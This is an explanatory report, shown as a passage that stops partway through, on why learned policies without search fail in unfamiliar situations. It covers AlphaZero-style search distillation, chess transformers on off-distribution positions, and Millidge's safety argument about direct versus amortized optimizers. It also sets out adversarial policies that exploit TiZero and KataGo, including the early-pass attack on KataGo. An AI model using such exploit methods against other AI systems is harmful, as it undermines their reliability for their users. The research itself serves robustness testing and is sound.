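# How learned policies fail in unfamiliar situations, and what search at decision time still adds

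## Background: learned policies, search and the question of small budgets

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A chess program uses one to choose a move, and a walking robot uses one to set the torque in its knees. A system can run a neural network once and act on the output, relying on training to have made that output good. It can also search, which in this report means generating several continuations of the current situation and comparing them before acting. Many of the strongest game-playing programs do both.

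Search uses compute at every decision, and whoever runs the system can cap that compute. A system's inference budget is the compute, tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), time or money it may use on one task after training. A learned policy needs very little of this budget because most of its compute was used in training. A system with a small budget can therefore still perform very well, and it isn't obvious what the limit prevents it from doing.

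### Working out an answer and knowing it by heart

Suppose a driver has to cross a city she has never visited. She traces a few routes on a map, estimates how long each would take and picks the fastest. A taxi driver who has worked the same streets for twenty years chooses a route without comparing alternatives. He decides faster and usually does about as well. But his skill comes from the trips he has made, so when a flood closes three bridges, he may do worse than a visitor whose map shows the closures.

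The stranger's method is direct optimization:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (where she is, where she is going, the traffic), $a$ is a possible action (a route), and $U(s,a)$ is a number for how good that action is in that situation, such as the negative of the travel time. The expression $\arg\max_a$ picks out the action with the largest $U$, and $a^*$ is that action. Nothing in the formula refers to earlier cases. Most real problems have far too many actions to check them all, so a practical direct optimizer checks some candidates and keeps the best.

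The taxi driver's method is amortized optimization. Training fits a network over many cases at once:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\left[L\big(f_\theta(s),\, a^*(s)\big)\right]$$

The network $f_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. Each training case $s$ has a good answer $a^*(s)$, and the loss $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from it. $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}$ is the average over cases, weighted by how often each appears in training, and $\theta^*$ denotes the weights that minimize the average loss. In a new situation, the trained system computes $f_{\theta^*}(s)$ and acts, no longer using $U$. Such a policy is called amortized.

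The word "amortize" comes from accounting, where it means to spread out a cost. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces its use here to researchers in variational inference, which fits approximate probability distributions to data. He adds that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had independently been doing the same thing, without the name, when they trained policies to control robots so that they didn't have to solve the control problem again at every instant.

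The formula requires good answers to copy. When none are available, training can instead maximize the average of $U(s, f_\theta(s))$ directly. Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* compares the two options. One weakness of copying is that it can average several good answers into a bad one. If two equally fast roads run around opposite sides of a lake, a network trained to minimize average squared distance will choose a direction between them, which leads into the lake.

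Learned policies can be far faster than optimizers. In one of the tutorial's examples, the situation is 45 numbers that describe the joints of a simulated humanoid, and the action is 17 torques. The learned policy handled a batch of 1,000 situations in 0.65 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than a standard optimizer that started from scratch on each. Amos scored both against a learned value estimate (a network's prediction of how well things will turn out), so the result shows the difference in speed but not how well the humanoid walks. He also warns that training the network often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. Training is worthwhile when similar problems keep coming up.

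Here $p(s)$ is the training distribution, meaning the situations a system met in training, weighted by how often it met them. Situations that are rare or absent there are off-distribution. A case with $p(s) = 0$ contributes nothing to the average, and a very rare case contributes almost nothing unless its loss is huge, so minimizing the average barely constrains what the network does in such cases. Its answer then depends on how it generalizes from other cases. For some mathematical problems, Amos suggests a fallback in which a program checks, with little computation, whether a proposed solution satisfies the conditions for an optimum and passes the failures to a slower solver. Go and city driving have no comparably quick way to check that a decision is optimal.

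### The amortization gap

How much does a system lose by recalling an answer when it could have worked one out? For a single case, the amortization gap is the difference in value between the best answer and the answer the network gives:

$$\text{gap}(s) = U\big(s, a^*(s)\big) - U\big(s, f_\theta(s)\big)$$

The amortization gap is zero when the network's answer is as good as the best one, and it can't be negative. The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. One turns an image into a probability distribution over a short hidden code, and the other rebuilds the image from that code. The first network chooses each distribution in a single pass. For each image, Cremer and colleagues also ran an optimizer on the distribution until its score stopped improving, then compared that score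 with the score of the network's distribution.

On handwritten digits the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability), about half the total error of 2.77. On pictures of clothing it was 4.22 out of 7.28, and on a simplified set of small colour photographs it was 37.47 out of 52.22. A larger network narrowed the clothing gap to 3.09. The optimizer may not have reached the best answer, in which case the real gaps are somewhat bigger.

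Cremer and colleagues measured the gap on the training images, so unfamiliarity can't be its only cause. A network that has to handle every case with one set of weights does somewhat worse than it could, even on cases it has trained on. Nothing in training works to keep the gap small on cases outside the training distribution.

### How the AlphaZero loop stores search in a network

In the second formula the good answers $a^*(s)$ simply appeared. For Go or chess at a superhuman level no human can write them down. In 2017 DeepMind published two programs that produced their own, AlphaGo Zero for Go and then AlphaZero for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started from random play with nothing but the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with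 a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things: $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move, and $v$, a value estimate for the position.
2. A tree search runs simulated lines of play forward from $s$. It leans towards moves with a high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, moves that have led to positions with high value estimates, and moves it has tried less often than the others. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.
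3. The search turns its visit counts, the number of simulated lines that went through each move, into a new set of probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These usually favour much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does. The program picks its actual move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
4. When the game ends, the program records the result $z$ (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and in AlphaZero 0 for a draw) and stores $s$, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$ for every position along the way.
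5. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the loss $l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ small. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so it pulls the network towards the search's choices. The third discourages large weights, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.
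6. The updated network goes back to the first step, where it now guides a better search.

The fifth step is distillation of search, which trains a policy to reproduce the choices of a slower search. The search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ stand in for $a^*(s)$, so an amortized optimizer is trained on answers that a direct optimizer computes. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small; the policy becomes strong through many rounds.

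AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and produced 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, a reasonable assumption for Go, the run included close to a billion searches and about 1.6 trillion simulated lines of play. A player who later gives the program 1,600 simulations for one move adds about a billionth of that. AlphaZero also used far more chips to generate games than to train its networks, with 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generating games and 64 second-generation ones doing the training.

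Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same idea under the name Expert Iteration, with the search as "expert" and the network as "apprentice". They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to copy a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations had raised its win rate to only 56%.

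In Hex, a single pass through a network replaced 10,000 simulations with no visible loss of strength. The board was small (9×9) and the plain search had no learned guidance, so the network had a fixed and fairly modest target to match. AlphaGo Zero's target kept getting stronger, because each improvement in the network also improved the search. After the longer, 40-day run, Silver and colleagues rated the full program, with search, at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055.

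A gap of more than 2,000 points is huge, and it counts against the view that search at decision time has become superfluous. But the network's rating of 3,055 is within 90 points of that of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. After two years of progress, a network could play at roughly that level without looking ahead.

Researchers now apply similar methods to language models. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game programs of the AlphaZero family, recorded what their searches preferred and rejected, and turned the records into written reasoning to train a small language model. The model gets no search information when it answers. Its win rate on games held out of its training rose from 15% to 45%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks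 rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the size of the gains depended on the base model. The mathematics result is more surprising, since the training material contained only board games.

### Millidge's distinction

The terms "direct" and "amortized" entered discussions of AI safety largely through Beren Millidge's 2022 *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written as part of work at the AI safety company Conjecture. Millidge objected that people worried about AI tended to picture an extremely powerful direct optimizer, while almost all modern machine learning is amortized. He thought the two would fail in quite different ways.

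According to Millidge, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior. In a new situation, with enough compute, it may choose an action that nothing in that behavior suggested. It is limited mainly by the compute and time needed to search an exponentially growing tree of possibilities. An amortized optimizer is limited by how far its network generalizes, and Millidge doubted that current networks could generalize arbitrarily far beyond their training data.

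He imagines giving both optimizers unlimited compute. The direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem. The amortized one arrives at the best possible statistical model of the solutions in its data, which may not include the best solution. His example is a language model prompted for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book exists in the training text, so a better model of that text only gets better at reproducing what people today would guess the book contains. He concludes that if the data give little weight to dangerous behaviour, more compute should make an amortized system safer, and most of the remaining risk lies in generalizing wrongly.

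Millidge's argument that amortized systems stay near their training data is strongest for a network trained on a fixed collection of human examples. It is weaker for the AlphaZero loop, where search keeps adding to the collection and improving it. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences previously unknown in professional play. A network trained on those games can stay close to its training data and still play moves no human has seen. So even if Millidge is right, amortized systems may not stay near what people know or expect, which is what matters for safety.

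His claim about direct optimizers also needs a qualification. In the formula, the search uses the true $U$, but AlphaZero's search relies on the network's value estimate wherever a simulated line stops before the end of the game, so the network's mistakes can mislead the search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives this kind of caution after describing AlphaZero, noting that humans have beaten "superhuman" Go programs through adversarial attacks.

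Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid, mostly amortized with some direct optimization on top, though he said he was highly uncertain about this. He also said that a network might learn to search within its own computation, and he regarded a language model's written step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of planning. Either would blur the line between the two kinds of optimizer. Eric Drexler's case for AI delivered as bounded services relies partly on the hope that limits on each task keep a capable system predictable, and either would complicate that hope as well.

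Training involves a vast amount of optimization, and a learned policy can use the results with almost no further computation. A small inference budget leaves little room for search on the problem at hand, which seems to limit what a system can invent. What does the budget still limit, given what the policy has already learned?

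## Why a policy without search weakens in unfamiliar situations

A policy that acts without searching relies only on its training, so its performance depends on how well that training generalizes to the situation it faces. Training often generalizes very well, but when it doesn't, part of the reason is the training objective.

### Rare cases in an average

Rare cases barely affect the average loss that training minimizes, and a small calculation shows how little they count. Suppose one class of situations comes up once in every 1,000 training cases, and the network's errors there are about as large as its errors elsewhere. If $\ell$ is that ordinary loss, the average is

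$$0.999\,\ell + 0.001\,\ell = \ell$$

and the rare class contributes 0.1% of it.

A shortcut that fails only in the rare class therefore costs very little. Imagine a network that judges who is ahead in a chess game partly by checking whether each side still has its queen. This works in almost every position. It goes badly wrong when a pawn has crossed the board and become a second queen, which we can suppose happens in one position in 1,000. Let the loss be the share of positions that the network misjudges, and let that share be 10% for ordinary positions. With the shortcut, the network also misjudges every position in the rare class, so its average is

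$$0.999 \times 10\% + 0.001 \times 100\% = 10.09\%$$

A network that evaluated the rare class perfectly would have an average error of 9.99%. It would behave completely differently from a network using the shortcut when there is a second queen on the board, but the two differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in average error, the measure used in training. If learning the exception raised the error on ordinary positions from 10% to 10.11%, the average error would be higher than with the shortcut.

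A policy can still learn the exception. A billion training cases would include a million from the rare class, and a large network may be able to learn from them without getting worse at anything else. Some losses also penalize confident mistakes heavily. But even if the loss on a rare case were 20 times the loss on an ordinary one, the rare class would make up only about 2% of the total loss, so the pressure to learn the exception would still be weak.

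### How one mistake leads to another

In driving, chess or football, a policy's action helps determine the next situation. One mistake can therefore lead to a situation that training covered less well, where another mistake is more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert. Such a policy is normally trained on a fixed set of situations recorded from the expert, but in use it meets the situations that its own actions produce. Ross and Bagnell found that the policy's regret, meaning how much worse it performs than the expert, can grow with the square of the length of the task.

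Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, where each step costs at most 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation the expert would meet. The bound follows because at each of the $T$ steps the policy has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving the expert's path for the first time, so the chance that it leaves at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. After leaving, it can incur a cost of at most 1 on each remaining step, or at most $T$ in total. Multiplying these two limits gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

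With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound allows a regret of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. This is already the maximum possible regret over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The picture improves if the policy trains on the situations that it reaches itself. If $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in those situations, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

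where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the same 1% error rate over 100 steps allows a regret of only 1.

The quadratic bound covers the worst case, so most tasks should turn out better. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a policy predicts a sequence one output at a time, using the previous output as its input. The policy makes about 1 mistake in 100 steps when it always receives the correct previous output. When it uses its own outputs instead, their formula gives about 28.7 mistakes in 100 steps. This is the expected number if each slip makes the following outputs wrong until another slip cancels it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) has reopened the question of how much task length matters for policies that copy an expert.

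Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The policy acts, and an expert records the action they would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these situations and actions to the training set, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

In Super Tux Kart, one of two video games used to test DAgger, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. When the controller learned by ordinary copying, more laps from the expert didn't reduce the number of falls. The laps were much alike and contained little about how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

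The other game was Super Mario Bros., and its expert was a planning program that could simulate exactly what each action would lead to. Training a policy to copy this planner was a small case of distillation of search. Ordinary copying again stopped improving as the data grew, because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle and its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. The copy sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle. DAgger let the copy get stuck during training, recorded what the planner would do there, and produced policies that could get free.

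The better bound helps only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If a mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the old one. DAgger also needs an expert who can choose an action in any situation the policy reaches. In AlphaZero's training loop, search serves as that expert, so self-play largely avoids the mismatch that left Mario stuck, though the program still trains only on positions from its own play.

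### A chess network at grandmaster level

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a neural network to reproduce the results of a chess engine's search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

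They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters (adjustable weights). To choose a move, the program scores every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the replies that might follow.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting only solutions in which every move was correct. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain this score. A policy without search can therefore handle many positions it has never seen, provided they resemble the ones it trained on.

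The network did much worse against other programs than against people. Its rating against programs was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training data. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

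The last explanation has some support from strong human players who reviewed the games and found that most of the losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game the network took a pawn with its bishop, and its opponent won the bishop by advancing another pawn. A short look ahead would have revealed the problem. These were ordinary games that began from standard openings, so a policy can fail in ordinary play when a position looks like many good ones but differs in a detail that matters.

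Ruoss and colleagues also list two technical weaknesses. The network's input includes the current board but not the moves that led to it, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which ends the game in a draw. It can also fail to finish games it is winning easily. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves scored no better than a checkmate in five. Since the network doesn't store a plan from one move to the next, it can switch between several winning plans without completing any. As a workaround, whenever the five best moves all seemed almost certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. The published rating therefore includes a little search in games that were already nearly won.

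One of their side experiments bears directly on the argument about rare cases. Common openings recur throughout the 10 million games, and the researchers had removed duplicate positions before training. For comparison, they trained a small network on positions from the same games, weighted by how often each position occurred. Its puzzle accuracy was 49.9%, against 83.3% for the same kind of network trained without the duplicates. Giving less weight to familiar positions was enough to produce the difference, probably because the network then trained on a wider variety of positions.

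The clearest change of distribution came in an experiment with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but keeps the ordinary rules for how they move. A smaller network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2,054 in standard games and 1,539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the two ratings aren't on quite the same scale, but a drop of more than 500 points is too large for the difference in scale to explain.

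### Positions removed from training

A falling rating doesn't show whether the network failed to follow the rules for moving pieces or followed them but played badly. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) designed tests that distinguish these two failures.

They started from the same collection of positions and removed every board that could only have arisen through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards made up just 0.43% of the data, so removing them took away only about 0.43% of the loss, if the errors on them were of ordinary size.

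The researchers trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the remaining data to predict Stockfish's best move from a board position in one pass. The model could output illegal moves, so its legal moves are evidence that it had learned the rules. The table shows its results on familiar positions and on six kinds that were absent from its training, using agreement with Stockfish to measure strategy.

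| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
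| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network still followed the rules very well. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay in place because it shields its own king. These four failures came from 342 positions that contained a pin. In the last row, where boards held up to 15 white knights, nine out of ten moves were legal.

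The network can apply the knight's movement rule to a board with 15 knights, plausibly because a knight moves the same way in every position and the network learned the rule thoroughly from hundreds of millions of ordinary boards. The legality errors on the puzzles involved pinned pieces, whose legal moves depend on several pieces at once.

Strategy is harder to judge from these numbers. The puzzles are the fairest test because each has one clearly best move. The network did almost as well on them with promoted pieces as without. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, so a network could play well and still rarely match Stockfish's first choice. A high match rate with its top ten moves is also weak evidence of skill there, because a starting position allows at most 20 legal moves.

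Mészáros and colleagues treat the row with many knights and rooks as the one complete failure of strategy, but Black has only a king on those boards. White is so far ahead that many moves Stockfish would rank low must still win. The steep fall on game positions with extra pieces is probably better evidence of a real weakness, although these positions come from later in the game than the familiar ones, so the two sets aren't perfectly matched.

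The results from whole games are clearer. The network played 500 games of standard chess and 500 of Chess960 against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 61% in standard chess and came third of the six players. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth. It did worse in Chess960 even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in each game, so the network never had to play the unfamiliar opening itself.

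The last variant, Horde, changes Black's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, while White still wins by checkmate. The opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish that supports the rules of such variants. The network came last with 15%. It won 45 of its 250 games as Black, against 31 as White, even though it had never trained for Black's goal. Mészáros and colleagues observed that the network still treated capturing pieces as good, which is most of what Black needs to do in Horde.

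Small error rates add up over a long task, even when one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In Horde, 95.96% of the network's moves were legal. If errors were independent, the network would attempt at least one illegal move in about four out of five 40-move games. In Chess960, where 99.36% of its moves were legal, it would do so in a little under a quarter of games of that length.

The network's Lichess ratings did not show the drop in Chess960. It was rated 1,571 there, compared with 1,550 in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches both variants in the same way, while people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so they too play worse in Chess960. This is plausible, but the Lichess games are a poor test of it. People made up 14% of the opponents in standard chess and 57% in Chess960, and the Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings on average.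 The network also beat a smaller share of the rated players in Chess960 (42.9%) than in standard chess (48.5%). The tournament results are more reliable because the network faced the same opponents in both variants.

All these results come from a network far weaker than the one that reached grandmaster level, partly because it learned from about a sixteenth as many examples. A stronger network might adapt its strategy better. Ruoss and colleagues measured a 500-point drop in a much better player, which suggests that strength alone doesn't solve the problem, but nobody has yet run the full set of tests on a grandmaster-level network.

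### Hidden weaknesses in simulated football

Board games have exact rules and no chance events. Google Research Football, a simulation of the sport, has eleven players on each side, and the same shot can go in one time and miss the next. TiZero, a policy for this game, learned by playing against itself for 45 days on a large computer cluster and beat all earlier learned policies by a wide margin.

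Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method for finding situations in which such a policy plays badly; it first appeared that January in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). The method varies the starting positions of the players and the ball. From each start $s$, it lets a weaker policy $R$ take over one team while TiZero, $Z$, controls the other, and compares the outcome with a game in which TiZero controls both:

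$$\text{regret}(s) = V_s(R, Z) - V_s(Z, Z)$$

$V_s$ is the first team's average result, counting 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores within a short time. A positive number means the weaker policy did better with the same players in the same places. For each weaker policy and each of 160 regions of the field, the method keeps the worst start found so far, then shifts the players and the ball slightly and tries again. The weaker policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game.

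From random starts, TiZero was stronger than these policies on average, but in about 90% of the starts that the search kept, a weaker policy did better. Some of that must be luck, because Samvelyan averaged only four runs per start, and a search that keeps the worst results will also keep some unlucky ones. But the recordings show TiZero repeating the same faults in different places. It passed to teammates who were plainly offside, giving the other side a free kick. It shot from narrow angles when a few more steps would have given it a wider one, and sometimes it shot into its own net.

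Offside may have carried over less well than the rules of chess because the two kinds of rule enter training differently. Every example the chess network copied was a legal move. TiZero learned from rewards, and it is free to pass offside, with a penalty that depends on where several players are standing. This makes offside more like the pinned piece than like the way a knight moves.

It is hard to know how often these faults would matter in a match, because the search could place 20 players anywhere, which an opponent can't do. Many of the starting positions it found may never come up in normal play.

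### Telling the causes apart

A policy can fail in an unfamiliar situation because it had too little training data, because its network couldn't represent the right rule, or because its training never included situations of that kind. These failures look alike from the outside but need different remedies, and the wrong remedy may achieve nothing.

If a policy is weak because it was trained on too little data, more data of the same kind should help. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and a million games, and accuracy on puzzles rose with the amount of data for every network size. The extra games covered the same range of positions more densely. With only 10,000 games, the larger networks began to overfit, meaning they fitted their training examples closely but did worse on new ones.

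No amount of data would enable the same program to recognise repeated positions. Two games can reach the same board, one for the first time and the other for the third, but the network receives the same description of both and has to treat them alike. The number of layers can also limit a network. In another test, all the networks had the same number of parameters, arranged in different numbers of layers. Those with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and those with eight solved 79.5%, but networks with four layers did worse than those with two, and going from 16 layers to 32 gained nothing. A network computes layer by layer, so a shallow one can carry out only a few steps in sequence, and some judgements in chess may need more. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that whether more data and larger networks would close the remaining gap to Stockfish is an open question.

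The obstacle in Mario is the clearest example of a situation missing from training. Training on more of the planner's own play didn't help. The same kind of simple controller learned to get free once its training included the moments when it was stuck, so it was already able to represent the solution. The cause is less certain in the chess tests. The network had not been trained on any Chess960 games, so missing experience is the obvious possible cause, but nobody retrained it on the variant to test whether its strategy would recover.

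Self-play can leave gaps of this kind even after an enormous amount of training. TiZero's players always sprint. Samvelyan found that an opponent who ran slowly with the ball could go past three defenders and score, because they tried to block his path instead of tackling him. A team that learns mainly against copies of itself will rarely meet a slow runner if those copies always sprint, and more days of the same training would mostly have produced more sprinting. Unlike a strange arrangement of 20 players, an opponent can produce a slow run in any match. People have also used unusual play to beat superhuman Go programs.

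## Adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs

Years of heavy use did not reveal the worst weaknesses of the Go program KataGo. David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It trains by self-play, much like AlphaZero, and enthusiasts and professionals play against it and use it to analyse their games. To find weaknesses these users had missed, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Such a program, called an adversarial policy, wins by steering one particular opponent into mistakes and need not play well against anyone else. That opponent, called the victim, stays fixed while the adversarial policy trains.

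### The rules the attacks depend on

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty areas that only its own stones border. People usually stop before capturing every dead stone, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these experiments, dead stones are removed only where the surrounding groups are provably safe, even if the player who owns those groups passes for the rest of the game. Anywhere else, a single enemy stone left in an area prevents the surrounding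 player from scoring the empty points there.

### Training against one opponent

AlphaZero trains a network by having it play itself and learn from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues replaced one side with a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

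They changed the tree search as well. When an ordinary search reaches the opponent's turn in a simulated line of play, it picks a reply as if the opponent were a copy of the searching program. The adversary's search runs KataGo's network instead and draws the reply from the resulting move probabilities:

$$a \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the simulated position and $a$ is the reply. Suppose KataGo's network usually blunders in $s$, although a good reply exists. An ordinary search would tend to find the good reply and avoid $s$. In the adversary's search, the simulated KataGo mostly blunders, so the search favors $s$. This simulation matches KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. A more faithful version runs KataGo's own search for every simulated reply, but the adversary's search then takes hundreds or thousands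 of times more computation, so the researchers used it only in side experiments.

The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it trained on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. It began against an early version from KataGo's published training history and moved on to a later one whenever it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, it then faced the final version with increasing search, up to 131,072 visits (simulated lines of play) per move. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move, with a network so small that evaluating a position took about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo needed.

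Anyone with enough compute could beat KataGo by training a better Go player, so an attack is interesting only if it is cheap or if it wins in some other way than by playing well. The quantity of interest is the victim's exploitability, meaning how much a perfect attacker could gain against it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v^*$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of attacker $\sigma$ against victim $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the maximum, but any trained attacker gives a lower bound on it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each player plays each colour equally often, $v^*$ is one half. A victim that loses 97% of its games to an attacker therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47. A losing attacker is only weak evidence that the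 victim is hard to exploit, since a better attacker may exist.

### How strong the victim was

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays at the level of a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738 on a scale where the world's best player had 3,845. They reached this figure through a chain of matches between programs, anchored to ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The rankings of similar KataGo bots on a public Go server suggest roughly the same level, near the top 100 players in Europe. This detailed estimate is more reliable than a passage where they describe the network as competitive with top professionals.

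KataGo's estimated rating rises quickly with search. With about 8 visits per move it reaches 3,063, which is within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits KataGo is stronger than any human, and with 512 its rating is around 4,500. These figures assume that a program which beats a strong player will also beat weaker players. That is a fair assumption for ordinary Go programs, but the adversaries violate it badly.

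### An early pass

The first adversary trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo surround nearly all the rest of the board, where the adversary has left some stones. A human would consider those stones dead and the game over. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the stones still on the board, where they cancel most of KataGo's score. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 134 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

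KataGo's losses in these games were real and not a technicality, because it had trained to play under these rules. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and this set was at least as common in its training as any other. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo follow human customs.

A neural network can judge such positions accurately. The adversary's own network, though far smaller than KataGo's, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and the true rate was 98.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games look very different from anything in KataGo's self-play. If so, the failure resembles that of the Mario policy that got stuck against obstacles.

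A little search was enough to stop this attack. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 it could no longer exploit KataGo at all. With the accurate but compute-intensive model of KataGo's search, the adversary still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. A hand-written patch that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change also worked, and the patched program won all 1,600 of its test games. But in some positions, whoever plays first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo had to play, and another adversary learned to set up these positions.

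### The ring attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This run took much more compute, 2,223 V100 days or about 14% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate. Most of it was for KataGo's searches near the end of the curriculum. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did.

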